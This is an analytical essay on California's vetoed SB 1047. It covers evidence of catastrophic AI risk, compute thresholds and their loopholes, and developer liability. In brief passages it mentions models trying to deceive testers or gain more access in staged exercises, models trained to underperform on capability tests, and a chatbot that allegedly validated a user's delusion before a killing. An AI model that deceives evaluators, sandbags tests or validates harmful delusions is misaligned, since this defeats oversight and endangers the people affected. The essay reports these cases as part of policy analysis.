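To cause $500 million of damage to infrastructure, an attacker who found a weakness in one system would still have to get into the right systems, stay there, and do more harm than the operators could quickly repair. A test in which a model breaks into a practice network measures the first of these steps, but it can't measure how well a real power company would respond. Tests of autonomous conduct have a similar problem. A model might try to deceive its testers or obtain more access in a staged exercise, but to cause a critical harm it would also have to succeed on a large scale in the real world.

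### From a test to an attack

The most common objection to this evidence is that trials differ from real attacks. Participants are not trying to kill anyone, and researchers provide some of what they need. Hong's team gave its novices an equipped laboratory, while a real attacker would have to obtain equipment and materials without alerting the police.

A trial can also underestimate the danger. OpenAI's participants had five hours and worked alone, while real attackers could work in groups for years. Someone with training who lacks one or two pieces of knowledge may also be more dangerous with a model's help than a novice, though most of the attention has gone to novices, who make up the largest pool of possible attackers.

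Representatives Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) concluded that the country should control the physical tools for making weapons. The history of bioterrorism partly supports this. Of the 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years in the database RAND's team used, only 36 involved a biological weapon, and the median death toll in those attacks was zero. OpenAI found that step-by-step guidance on dangerous biology was already easy to find online. It reasoned that because attacks are still rare, laboratory access and expertise are probably the bigger obstacles.

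But expertise is one thing a model might provide. RAND's team noted that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed in its attempts to use botulinum toxin because it didn't understand the bacterium. Controls on materials would also work alongside safeguards on models, so the case for material controls is a weak argument that models are safe.

Another objection is that defenders can also use AI to develop vaccines, detect outbreaks and repair software before anyone attacks it. In biology, however, the attacker may keep an advantage. According to RAND's team, a university laboratory could recreate a dangerous virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine against one could cost more than $1 billion to develop. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist whom Wiener quoted, expected AI models to be able to create novel pathogens soon and said that "today we cannot defend against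 those things". In computer security the balance is less clear, because the same model can find flaws for both defenders and attackers. The result depends on who gets the model first and how quickly operators install fixes. Cheaper defence could considerably reduce the expected harm, but a model could still materially enable an attack that got through.

Companies may also exaggerate the danger, because a model that could help build a weapon sounds impressive. This is a good reason to discount general warnings from chief executives, but it explains the 2025 classifications less well, since a high rating has drawbacks for the company. Anthropic said its new filters would require somewhat more computing power and might sometimes block legitimate questions. Companies also have reasons to understate danger, especially when a finding would delay a release. Testing by outsiders is the best check,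 and the results were mixed. Zhang and Knight's trial supported the companies' concern about knowledge, while Hong's laboratory trial found much less practical help than the ratings might lead people to expect.

### Has any event met the definition?

By December 2026, nobody had publicly established that an AI model had caused or materially enabled a harm on the scale SB 1047 defines, in the July incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face or any other event.

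People had misused AI long before then. In 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo cited scams and nonconsensual pornography as examples, and pointed to a report that the FBI had found people using AI for sexual extortion. These crimes can ruin a victim's life, but they fell far short of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A person also usually directs them, so they generally would not fall under the bill's provision for harm by autonomous models. The legislature did not say whether losses from thousands of separate frauds involving one model could be added together.

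No event has qualified as a critical harm partly because the bill counted only harms caused by covered models and their derivatives, and few models are known to have passed 10^26 operations. A catastrophe caused with the help of GPT-4 would not have counted. Because the bill was vetoed, developers also never filed the incident reports it would have required, so there could be near misses that the public doesn't know about.

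More than two years without a known catastrophe is evidence against confident predictions that one was imminent. If the chance had been 90% a year, two years without one would have had a 1% chance of happening. The lack of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence against Wiener's premise, which was only that substantially larger models may have hazardous capabilities. Even if the chance were 20% a year, which would be an alarming risk, two years would pass without a catastrophe 64% of the time.

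## Does training compute pick out the dangerous models?

Wiener's fourth premise was that the state should require tests of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Someone can accept that larger models may be dangerous and still think a compute threshold is a poor way to find them. In 2024, training compute was a reasonable guide to which models would be the most capable. But the threshold would probably have missed GPT-5 in August 2025, even though OpenAI rated the model's reasoning version "High" for biological capability as a precaution.

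### How the definition of a covered model changed

The April 16, 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model likely to do as well on common benchmarks as one trained with that much compute "in 2024".

The date mattered because training methods improve, so developers need less compute each year to match a model trained with 2024 methods. If efficiency doubles every eight to nine months, as Scharre estimated, 10^25 operations would have been enough within about two and a half years. The bill would therefore have covered smaller training runs over time.

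The clause was hard to apply, though. Developers would have had to compare their models with one trained using more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and nobody is known to have trained such a model that year.

The California Legislature's June 5 draft dropped the performance clause and added a cost test. From then on, the bill covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing.

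| Version (2024) | New models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 draft | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Always a derivative of the original |
| June 5 draft | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | No longer a derivative if fine-tuning used over 25% of the original's compute |
| June 18 committee amendments | Same, but an agency could revise the compute figure from 2027 | A new covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations |
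| Final text | Same | A new covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |

The fine-tuning rules decided when responsibility passed from the original developer to whoever had changed the model. Under the April draft, responsibility never passed, so a company that released an open-weight model might have had to answer for a system that someone else had largely rebuilt. The final rule transferred responsibility only if the modification used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that this was the right figure. They cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked specifications suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Someone could therefore make a safe model unsafe with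 far less compute than the amount that would make them responsible for it.

The $10 million minimum was added in August. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's co-sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning would have no obligations, and that no agency could change the figure. The California Legislature's final text put the same minimum into its definition of a covered model derivative, which apparently went further than the drafters intended. Read literally, a copy of a covered model fine-tuned for $10,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative of one. The original developer still had to test for the risks of such changes before release, so the mistake might not have mattered much in practice.

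### What $100 million buys

Because a new model had to pass both tests, the bill's reach depended on the price of computing. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second at 40% utilisation. A run exactly at the threshold would have cost:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours
- 69.4 million × $2 an hour ≈ $139 million

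At $2 an hour, any model trained with more than 10^26 operations also passed the dollar test. Below about $1.44 an hour, a training run at that threshold would cost less than $100 million, and the dollar test would determine which models the bill covered.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest run the bill would cover |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
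| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |

Estimates at the time put the cost of 10^26 operations on either side of $100 million. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote in July that they cost roughly that much. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimated $70 million, using a price of $1.80 an hour that it called rather optimistic. At that price the calculation above gives $125 million, so Heim and Koessler must have assumed that each chip did nearly twice as much useful work. If they were right, training would have reached $100 million only at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, making that the bill's real threshold from the start. The final text left the estimate to the developer, who had to assess the cost "reasonably" from average market prices, and a company close to $100 million would have had a reason to prefer the lower figure.

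Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the bill had previously grown stronger over time and would now grow weaker. He expected the cost of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million before the end of 2024. Heim and Koessler cite a slower trend, in which the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a cost of $139 million would fall to $100 million in about a year.

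The largest models would have stayed covered as prices fell, because the biggest training runs were growing much faster than prices were falling. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. At $2 an hour, that would have cost about $640 million, and the model would have remained covered until the price fell to about 31 cents. Models from companies a year or two behind the leaders would have stopped being covered. Mowshowitz thought this might not matter much, since someone else would already have trained something bigger. But if a model costing $200 million to train is dangerous, an equally capable one costing $50 million is no safer, and more people can afford to make it.

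The dollar test also limited the Government Operations Agency, the state body that was to reset the compute figures each year from 2027. The agency could raise the 10^26 threshold as far as the evidence justified, but it had little room to lower it. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the threshold below that would not have covered any more models. The Assembly committee's staff thought it "not unthinkable" that a model trained with 10^25 operations would one day be able to cause a critical harm. Such a model would cost about $14 million to train, so only the legislature could have brought it under the bill.

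### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Two of the best open-weight models of 2024 illustrate the definition. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December, is a "mixture of experts", meaning each token passes through only part of the model. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

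| Model | Estimated operations | Cost at $2 per H100-hour | Covered by SB 1047? | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5 million | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | $53 million | No | Yes |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | $640 million | Yes | Yes |

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, though it was trained with less than a tenth of the compute. A threshold between the two, such as the European Union's, therefore covers the weaker model but not the stronger one. Nobody has shown that either model could cause a critical harm, so excluding both from SB 1047 may well have been right. But the comparison shows that compute is an unreliable way to rank models from different developers. Meta released its model only five months earlier. At the average rate of progress Scharre described, methods would have become about 1.5 times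 as efficient in that time, so most of the difference in efficiency must come from how the two companies build models.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which appeared while the bill was in the Assembly, was the most thorough criticism of these thresholds. It called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker ran the research lab of Cohere, an AI company with a commercial interest in the rules, and Cohere based a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, on her essay. But most of her points are technical and can be checked.

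One of her arguments is that small models were catching up. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among those with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Like her comparison of Llama and Falcon, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because it ranks models by parameters and not by training compute. Her stronger evidence is that models also improve through cleaner data, training on a stronger model's outputs, access to search tools and room for longer inputs, all of which add few or no training operations. For instance, a user could paste sensitive biological data into a model that can read whole books at once, without changing the model's training compute.

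Hooker also objected that counting training compute ignores safety work. Two models with the same training compute are treated the same, even if only one has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. This is less of a problem for SB 1047 than she suggests, because the threshold determined which developers had to test their models, and the bill required them to take safeguards into account when testing.

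Her essay is strongest on specialised models. A system trained on genetic sequences might help design a pathogen even if it can't write prose, and such systems are much smaller than general-purpose models. Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. By mid-2024 one model, xTrimoPGLM, had exceeded it by a factor of six. SB 1047 had no separate threshold for such models, and its general threshold was more than 150 times the compute used to train xTrimoPGLM.

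The bill left out the danger from specialised biological models, but a separate threshold for them would have had its own problems. Hooker noted that models near the federal biological threshold did not seem clearly riskier than earlier ones, and that a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a separate threshold made sense at all, because specialised biological tools need only about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so the rule would cover a great many laboratories. Researchers also know much less about how these tools improve with scale.

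Some of her questions about counting are easier to answer than she implies. She asked whether the total for a mixture-of-experts model should include every expert or only the active ones. SB 1047 counted the operations used in training, and each token trains only the experts it passes through, so the figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 3.3 × 10^24. Applying the rule of thumb to all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, far more operations than the training used. The right count is less clear when a product combines several separately trained models, or when one company continues training another's model. The final text defined fine-tuning as further training of a covered model, so it did not clearly say whether a company that continued training a smaller model had to count the first developer's operations.

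### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, accepted much of this. More training compute tends to come with lower loss, lower loss with more capability, and more capability with more risk. None of these links is perfect, so they called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defended it for the more limited job of separating the few models worth examining from the many that almost certainly aren't.

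A first filter has to work before anyone has examined the model. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take before they start, and can secure it against theft from the first day. Capability tests come too late for that. Training compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Finally, a compute threshold spares small firms, since anyone who can afford a run that large can afford to test the model it produces.

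Other laws also filter by size. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform with 44 million users may be more harmful than one with 46 million, but lawmakers had to set a threshold somewhere, and platforms can count their users.

The argument also depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in models above the threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, argued that frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". That was true then, and if it had stayed true, a small model that caught up later would have mattered less, because tests on its larger predecessor would already have shown regulators what to expect. GPT-5 is the best evidence that it did not stay true, although there was still some warning.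 OpenAI had given ChatGPT agent the same rating a month earlier, and Anthropic had taken similar precautions in May with Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI estimates is slightly above the threshold.

Heim and Koessler expected any such change to be gradual. They thought improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others with far more compute. They advised regulators to count pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. Within months, reasoning models made that advice look mistaken. The bill's wording was better than theirs on this point because it counted all operations used in training and so included reinforcement learning.

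The two researchers attached a condition that SB 1047 only partly met. They wanted the threshold to trigger reporting and testing, and the test results to decide what a developer must then do. The bill's ban on release met this condition because it depended on whether an unreasonable risk remained. But they also wanted developers to be able to drop precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. The April draft allowed this by exempting models no more capable than one already known to be harmless. Critics called the exemption unworkable, and the Assembly committee removed it in June. Under the final text, the developer of a covered model that had passed every test still had to pay for an audit each year.

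Heim and Koessler also wrote that tort law, under which people sue over injuries, "should of course not hinge on compute thresholds". The bill's new duty of care depended on one, although the bill left existing law in place for every other model. A victim's injury is the same whether the model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train or 1.1 × 10^26, so the argument for using a compute threshold as a filter gives little support to using it to decide who owes a special duty of care.

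### Distillation, inference and other loopholes

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student picks up much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the compute. SB 1047 would not have covered most students, because a derivative had to be a copy of a covered model and a student is a new model with its own weights. The bill required developers to consider whether their model could help create another covered model, but a student below the threshold would not count as one.

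DeepSeek may be an example. In January 2025 OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. If DeepSeek did, its models relied partly on compute that OpenAI used, which a count of DeepSeek's own training compute would leave out.

Training compute does not include inference compute, the computing power a model uses to answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on catastrophic risk, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if developers came to rely on giving deployed models more inference compute, this would derail regulation based on training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) roughly estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. With that much extra compute per answer, a model trained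 with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26.

A company with millions of customers could not pay that much for every question, but someone planning an attack might need only a few hundred good answers and could afford them. So this loophole matters more for the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent than for ordinary commercial use, at least on tasks where more thinking helps.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a repair for each loophole they examined.

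| Technique | How it keeps a model below the threshold | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The developer stops the main run early and adds ability afterwards | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Distillation and other reuse | The new model learns from an existing one | Assume it saved up to ten times its own compute |
| Model expansion | The developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | Assume a saving of 20–76% |
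| Extra inference | The developer spends on answering instead of training | Include inference compute in the count |

Under the second repair, a student trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could count as 2 × 10^26 and come under a law like SB 1047. But these adjustments give up the threshold's main advantage, which is that developers can count their operations. The tenfold saving is an estimate, and Pistillo and Villalobos say the experiments behind such figures were not designed to measure them. Companies would argue about how much of their data came from another model and how much that data had helped. It is also unclear how anyone would count inference compute in advance, since it depends on what users do after release.

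Spreading a training run over many sites could also weaken outside checks. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* pointed out that the bill's customer checks at computing clusters depended on the compute threshold too. If a developer split a run among several providers, each might see only a job too small to trigger the checks. The developer would still know the total and have to comply, but the state would find it harder to catch one that lied.

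*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) listed largely the same weaknesses and called falling compute requirements the most widely discussed threat to this kind of regulation.

### Should the threshold move?

As training methods improve, models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable, which seems to call for a lower threshold. But a fixed threshold also catches more models every year, as computing gets cheaper and developers train larger models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will have passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 will have passed 10^25. Lowering the threshold to keep up with better methods would add many more, some from universities and small companies, and regulators might not have the staff to look at them all.

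Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts to cover a set percentage of each year's models, combined with an index of several risk measures. A percentage would keep the number of regulated models manageable. However, it would cover the top models even in a year when none was dangerous, and developers could not know before training whether their models would be in the top group, because that would depend on what their rivals released.

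Heim and Koessler preferred to let regulators revise the compute threshold as they learned more. They noted it might have to go up if models of a given size turned out to be harmless or if society got better at defending itself. SB 1047 took roughly this approach, except for the dollar test.

In his veto message, Newsom objected to a threshold based on cost and computation, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts he then appointed, described thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools." The report recommended that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as update the number, whereas the agency in SB 1047 could have updated only the number.

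### Capability tests, company size and the European rule

Regulators could instead classify models by what they can do. Capability indicates risk more directly than compute does, and a capability test could have flagged GPT-5. But the result can depend on how testers word a question, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that a model lacks it. A developer could also choose favourable tests or train a model to underperform when tested. Heim and Koessler therefore proposed using compute first, to identify which models to test for capability. They also considered effective compute, which adjusts for better methods, but advised regulators against it because there was no agreed way to measure it.

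Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Under their approach, the law would apply to a developer based on a feature of its business, such as its annual spending on AI research and development. OpenAI spent about $9 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so such a rule would have covered the company no matter how small it made GPT-5. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally, and it would remove the incentive to keep a training run just below a compute threshold.

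A rule based on company spending could miss a small company with a strong model. DeepSeek-V3's final training run cost a few million dollars. DeepSeek spent much more on staff, chips and experiments, but an outsider would have trouble finding out how much. A spending rule works only if rich companies are the only ones that can build dangerous models. SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million relied on the same assumption, so both would fail if dangerous models became cheap to build. California later combined compute with company size in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI.

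The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but can try to show that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria that include its capabilities, training data and number of users. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, notes that the Commission could designate a model distilled from a larger one in this way.

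This deals with both kinds of error better than SB 1047's final text did, because it can exempt a harmless large model and cover a capable small one such as DeepSeek-V3. The drawback is that a developer below the threshold can't be sure it will stay unregulated.

The European count is also broader because it is cumulative and, according to a recital in the Act, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training text produced by another model. This only partly closes the distillation loophole, because the student's total includes the compute used to generate the teacher's text but not the far larger amount used to train the teacher. A teacher with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^22 operations to generate 100 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the threshold.

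The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 kept the 10^25 presumption and addressed fine-tuning, which had troubled California's legislators. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 was also just under a third of its main threshold, but it was a fixed amount that didn't scale with the original model. For a model the size of Grok-3, it would have shifted responsibility after a modification using about 7% of the original compute, while the European rule would require five times as much.

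## Why the developer should be liable, and for what

The compute threshold determined which companies SB 1047 would cover, but it was not a reason to hold them liable for what strangers do with their models. That depended on the fifth premise, that the developer is the right party to hold liable. This was less new than many critics suggested, because anyone hurt by a careless AI developer could already sue under ordinary California law. The bill would have made a bigger change by giving developers duties that applied before anyone was hurt and letting the state enforce those duties in court.

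### What developers would have had to do

In the California Legislature's final text, the developer's duties began before training. It had to protect the model from theft and tampering, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, patient and well-funded attackers. It had to be able to stop the training run and shut down the model and any derivatives the developer controlled. It also had to write its safety and security protocol in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff were following it, put senior people in charge of compliance, and publish a redacted copy of the protocol.

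Once the model existed, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records that would let someone else repeat the tests. It had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make sure investigators could trace any harm back to the model. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, or put one to ordinary internal use.

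The developer hired the outside auditor itself and had to publish a redacted version of each yearly report. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance. It had to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened.

The whistleblower rules protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who took concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner. They applied even if the company had broken no law, and even if the model in question was too small to be covered, as long as the company had also developed a covered model. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

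The law firm Covington, on its blog Inside Global Tech, called all this "an expansive AI safety and security regime". Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had written in June that the bill's requirements were "not onerous". Both descriptions are fair, because the list of requirements is long, but a company keeping its public promises would already have done much of the work.

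### Fines, damages and court orders

Section 22606 of the bill gave the attorney general the power to sue. Victims got no new right to sue developers, although employees could ask a court to protect them from retaliation.

The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for any later violation.

| Model | Compute cost | First violation | Later violation |
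|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest covered training run | $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Grok-3, at $2 per chip-hour | $640 million | $64 million | $192 million |

The state could fine a developer only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The harm did not have to meet the bill's definition of a critical harm. The maximum fine depended on the cost of training the model, not on the damage. If two models cost the same to train, a developer whose carelessness led to a $500 million attack on the power grid faced the same maximum as one whose carelessness cost a single business $50,000.

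These fines would have been small for a large company, since $30 million is little more than OpenAI's estimated daily spending on research and training compute in 2025. The attorney general could also ask for damages, which had no cap, and for punitive damages under the state's existing rules. The final text did not say who would receive the damages, although the California Legislature's June 5 draft had said "persons aggrieved".

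To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered four factors:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risk of critical harm

None of these was conclusive. The comparison with other developers gave lagging companies a reason to catch up, but it would have been a poor guide if the whole industry was careless.

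The bill also blocked two ways of avoiding liability. A developer could not use its terms of service to make customers waive or assume its liability. And if affiliated companies had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably, a court could hold them jointly liable. Without this rule, a rich company might have avoided paying for harm by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with no money.

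### From perjury to reasonable care

The spring version of the bill asked developers to promise more. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a company that made a "positive safety determination" had to certify it under penalty of perjury to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. However, a company that made the determination in good faith but was wrong still complied if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other requirements.

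| | March draft | June 5 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or add safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" that there is none, or add safeguards | Reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risk |
| Paperwork | Safety determination under penalty of perjury | Exemption and annual certificate under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no mention of perjury |
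| State body | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency and a nine-member board |
| Fines | No harm needed | No harm needed | Only after harm or for imminent risk |
| Injunctions | Only after harm or for imminent risk | Only after harm or for imminent risk | For any violation |

Most of the changes in the last column came with the August amendments. Calvin explained the new standard, reasonable care, by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. The earlier standard, "reasonable assurance", sounded like a promise about how the model would turn out, even though the June draft said it did not mean certainty. Reasonable care is about how the developer behaved, so a developer can meet that standard even if its model causes harm.

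Many of these amendments came from Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated. In a July 23 letter, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators rewrote its enforcement. The company agreed that developers needed safety protocols and that the market would not give them enough reason to make those protocols work. But it thought the state would probably get the details wrong. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on the company's own safety policy, and the first time they applied it to a product, they found many ambiguities.

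Anthropic proposed relying on deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but the state would not judge its contents in advance. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if the catastrophe began with someone else's attack.

| Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with its main powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
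| Before harm, enforce only against missing, ignored or misrepresented protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines narrowed, but injunctions available for any violation |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Added |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Removed |
| Remove customer checks at computing clusters | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours kept |
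| Remove the open-ended category of critical harm | Kept |

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It expected AI to make serious misuse possible in as little as one to three years. Its remaining worries were mainly about audits, because auditors would have to check compliance with all the bill's requirements, including the loosely worded duty of reasonable care, under rules written by a state agency.

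Anthropic had argued in July that sceptics could accept deterrence, since a company that did not believe in catastrophic risk would be free to ignore it "at their own peril". This is the weakest part of the proposal, because a catastrophe would mostly harm the people near the power station or the laboratory, who would have had no say in the company's decision.

Lofgren and Eshoo, critics from outside the industry, acknowledged on August 19 that the amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but said its basic design still had substantial problems.

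### Could the state have sued before a disaster?

TechCrunch reported in August that the amended bill no longer let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe (excerpted in Slashdot's *California Weakens Bill To Prevent AI Disasters Before Final Vote*). Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* and the Columbia Journalism Review made the same claim. Eleveld and Jaisimha, who run a group that campaigns for AI transparency, likened the amended bill to holding an offshore oil driller accountable only after a spill (*California SB 1047*, 2024).

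The claim that the amendments removed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm is wrong. Under the final text, the attorney general could sue over any violation and ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, without showing that anyone had been hurt. Fines were possible for an imminent risk and for harms much smaller than a catastrophe. Anthropic, whose proposals had supposedly removed the power, complained in its August letter that the attorney general could still seek injunctions "before any harm has occurred". MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* more accurately reported that the amendments had narrowed penalties and kept injunctions.

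The mistakes in the early reports are understandable, because reporters were working from a summary before the amended text was out. They were also right that the bill had changed in an important way. The June version would have let the state fine a company for a bad safety protocol that had not hurt anyone, and the final text removed that power.

The amendments made injunctions easier to get in one respect, since the June draft had allowed them only in response to harm or an imminent risk. But Calvin noted that under existing California law, a court grants an injunction only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury. If the attorney general had tried to block a release in early 2025 using the uplift studies published the year before, a judge would probably have refused, because neither study found a statistically significant effect. A company's own test results showing that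 its model could help build a weapon would have made a much stronger case, and the bill required companies to keep such results.

### What negligence law already covered

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. It also covers companies and has no exception for software. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, applies unless a statute overrides it. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect software in general.

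The legal site Lawfare made the same point in May 2024, while SB 1047 was in the legislature. A frontier developer already owed reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably put at risk, and could be liable if it negligently developed, stored or released a model that caused physical harm or property damage. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer for developers and policymakers, covers developers whose models cause large-scale harm and those whose models other people use to cause it.

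Courts have since started to hear such cases. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss one of them, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the following January. These suits concern harm to individuals, including some who were not users. One is over the death of a woman whose son killed her, allegedly after a chatbot validated his delusion that she was plotting against him. No court has yet tried a case over harm on the scale that SB 1047 addressed.

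A classic formula for negligence, from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand, is that someone is careless if they skip a precaution for which

B < P × L

A developer is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than P × L, where L is the size of the loss and P is how much the precaution reduces the chance of that loss. Say a test costs $2 million and would lower the chance of a $1 billion attack by one percentage point. P × L is then $10 million, so skipping the test is negligent. If the test lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, P × L is $1 million, and the developer may reasonably skip it. For AI catastrophes, nobody knows P to within a factor of ten, so a trial over one would have repeated the whole argument about warning signs and uplift before a jury.

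The bill used the same reasonable-care standard as negligence law, so its additions mostly concerned waivers, evidence and enforcement. Lawfare noted that contracts can sometimes limit the ordinary duty of care, and the bill would have voided such waivers for its own duties. An ordinary plaintiff has to get evidence from the developer after an injury, but the bill would have required the developer to publish its protocol, keep its test results and undergo audits even before any injury. The attorney general could also have sued over a violation alone, whereas negligence law mainly compensates people after an injury.

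SB 1047 may also have filled a gap in negligence law, which gives only narrow protection against purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan argues that if a badly tested AI sales agent defrauds a customer, existing doctrine may leave nobody liable, because the developer had no duty to prevent that kind of loss and the model is not a person who can be sued. The bill counted property loss of at least $500 million from a model's autonomous crimes as a critical harm, so the attorney general could perhaps have sued where the victims could not.

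Section 22608 preserved every duty and remedy in existing law. Victims of a catastrophe could therefore have brought ruinous lawsuits against a developer whether or not the bill passed, even if the developer had complied with it fully. Some of the liability for misuse that opponents warned SB 1047 would create already existed.

### Why the developer?

The developer usually knows most about the model, since it chose the training data and can test versions that outsiders never see. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that the risks begin during development, since someone could steal a model, or the developer could lose control of it, before it has any customers. At that stage, only the developer and any thief could be held responsible.

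Suing the attacker is often pointless, because someone willing to cause mass casualties will not be deterred by a damages claim and could not pay it. The developer can pay at least part of the damages and can make the attack harder beforehand.

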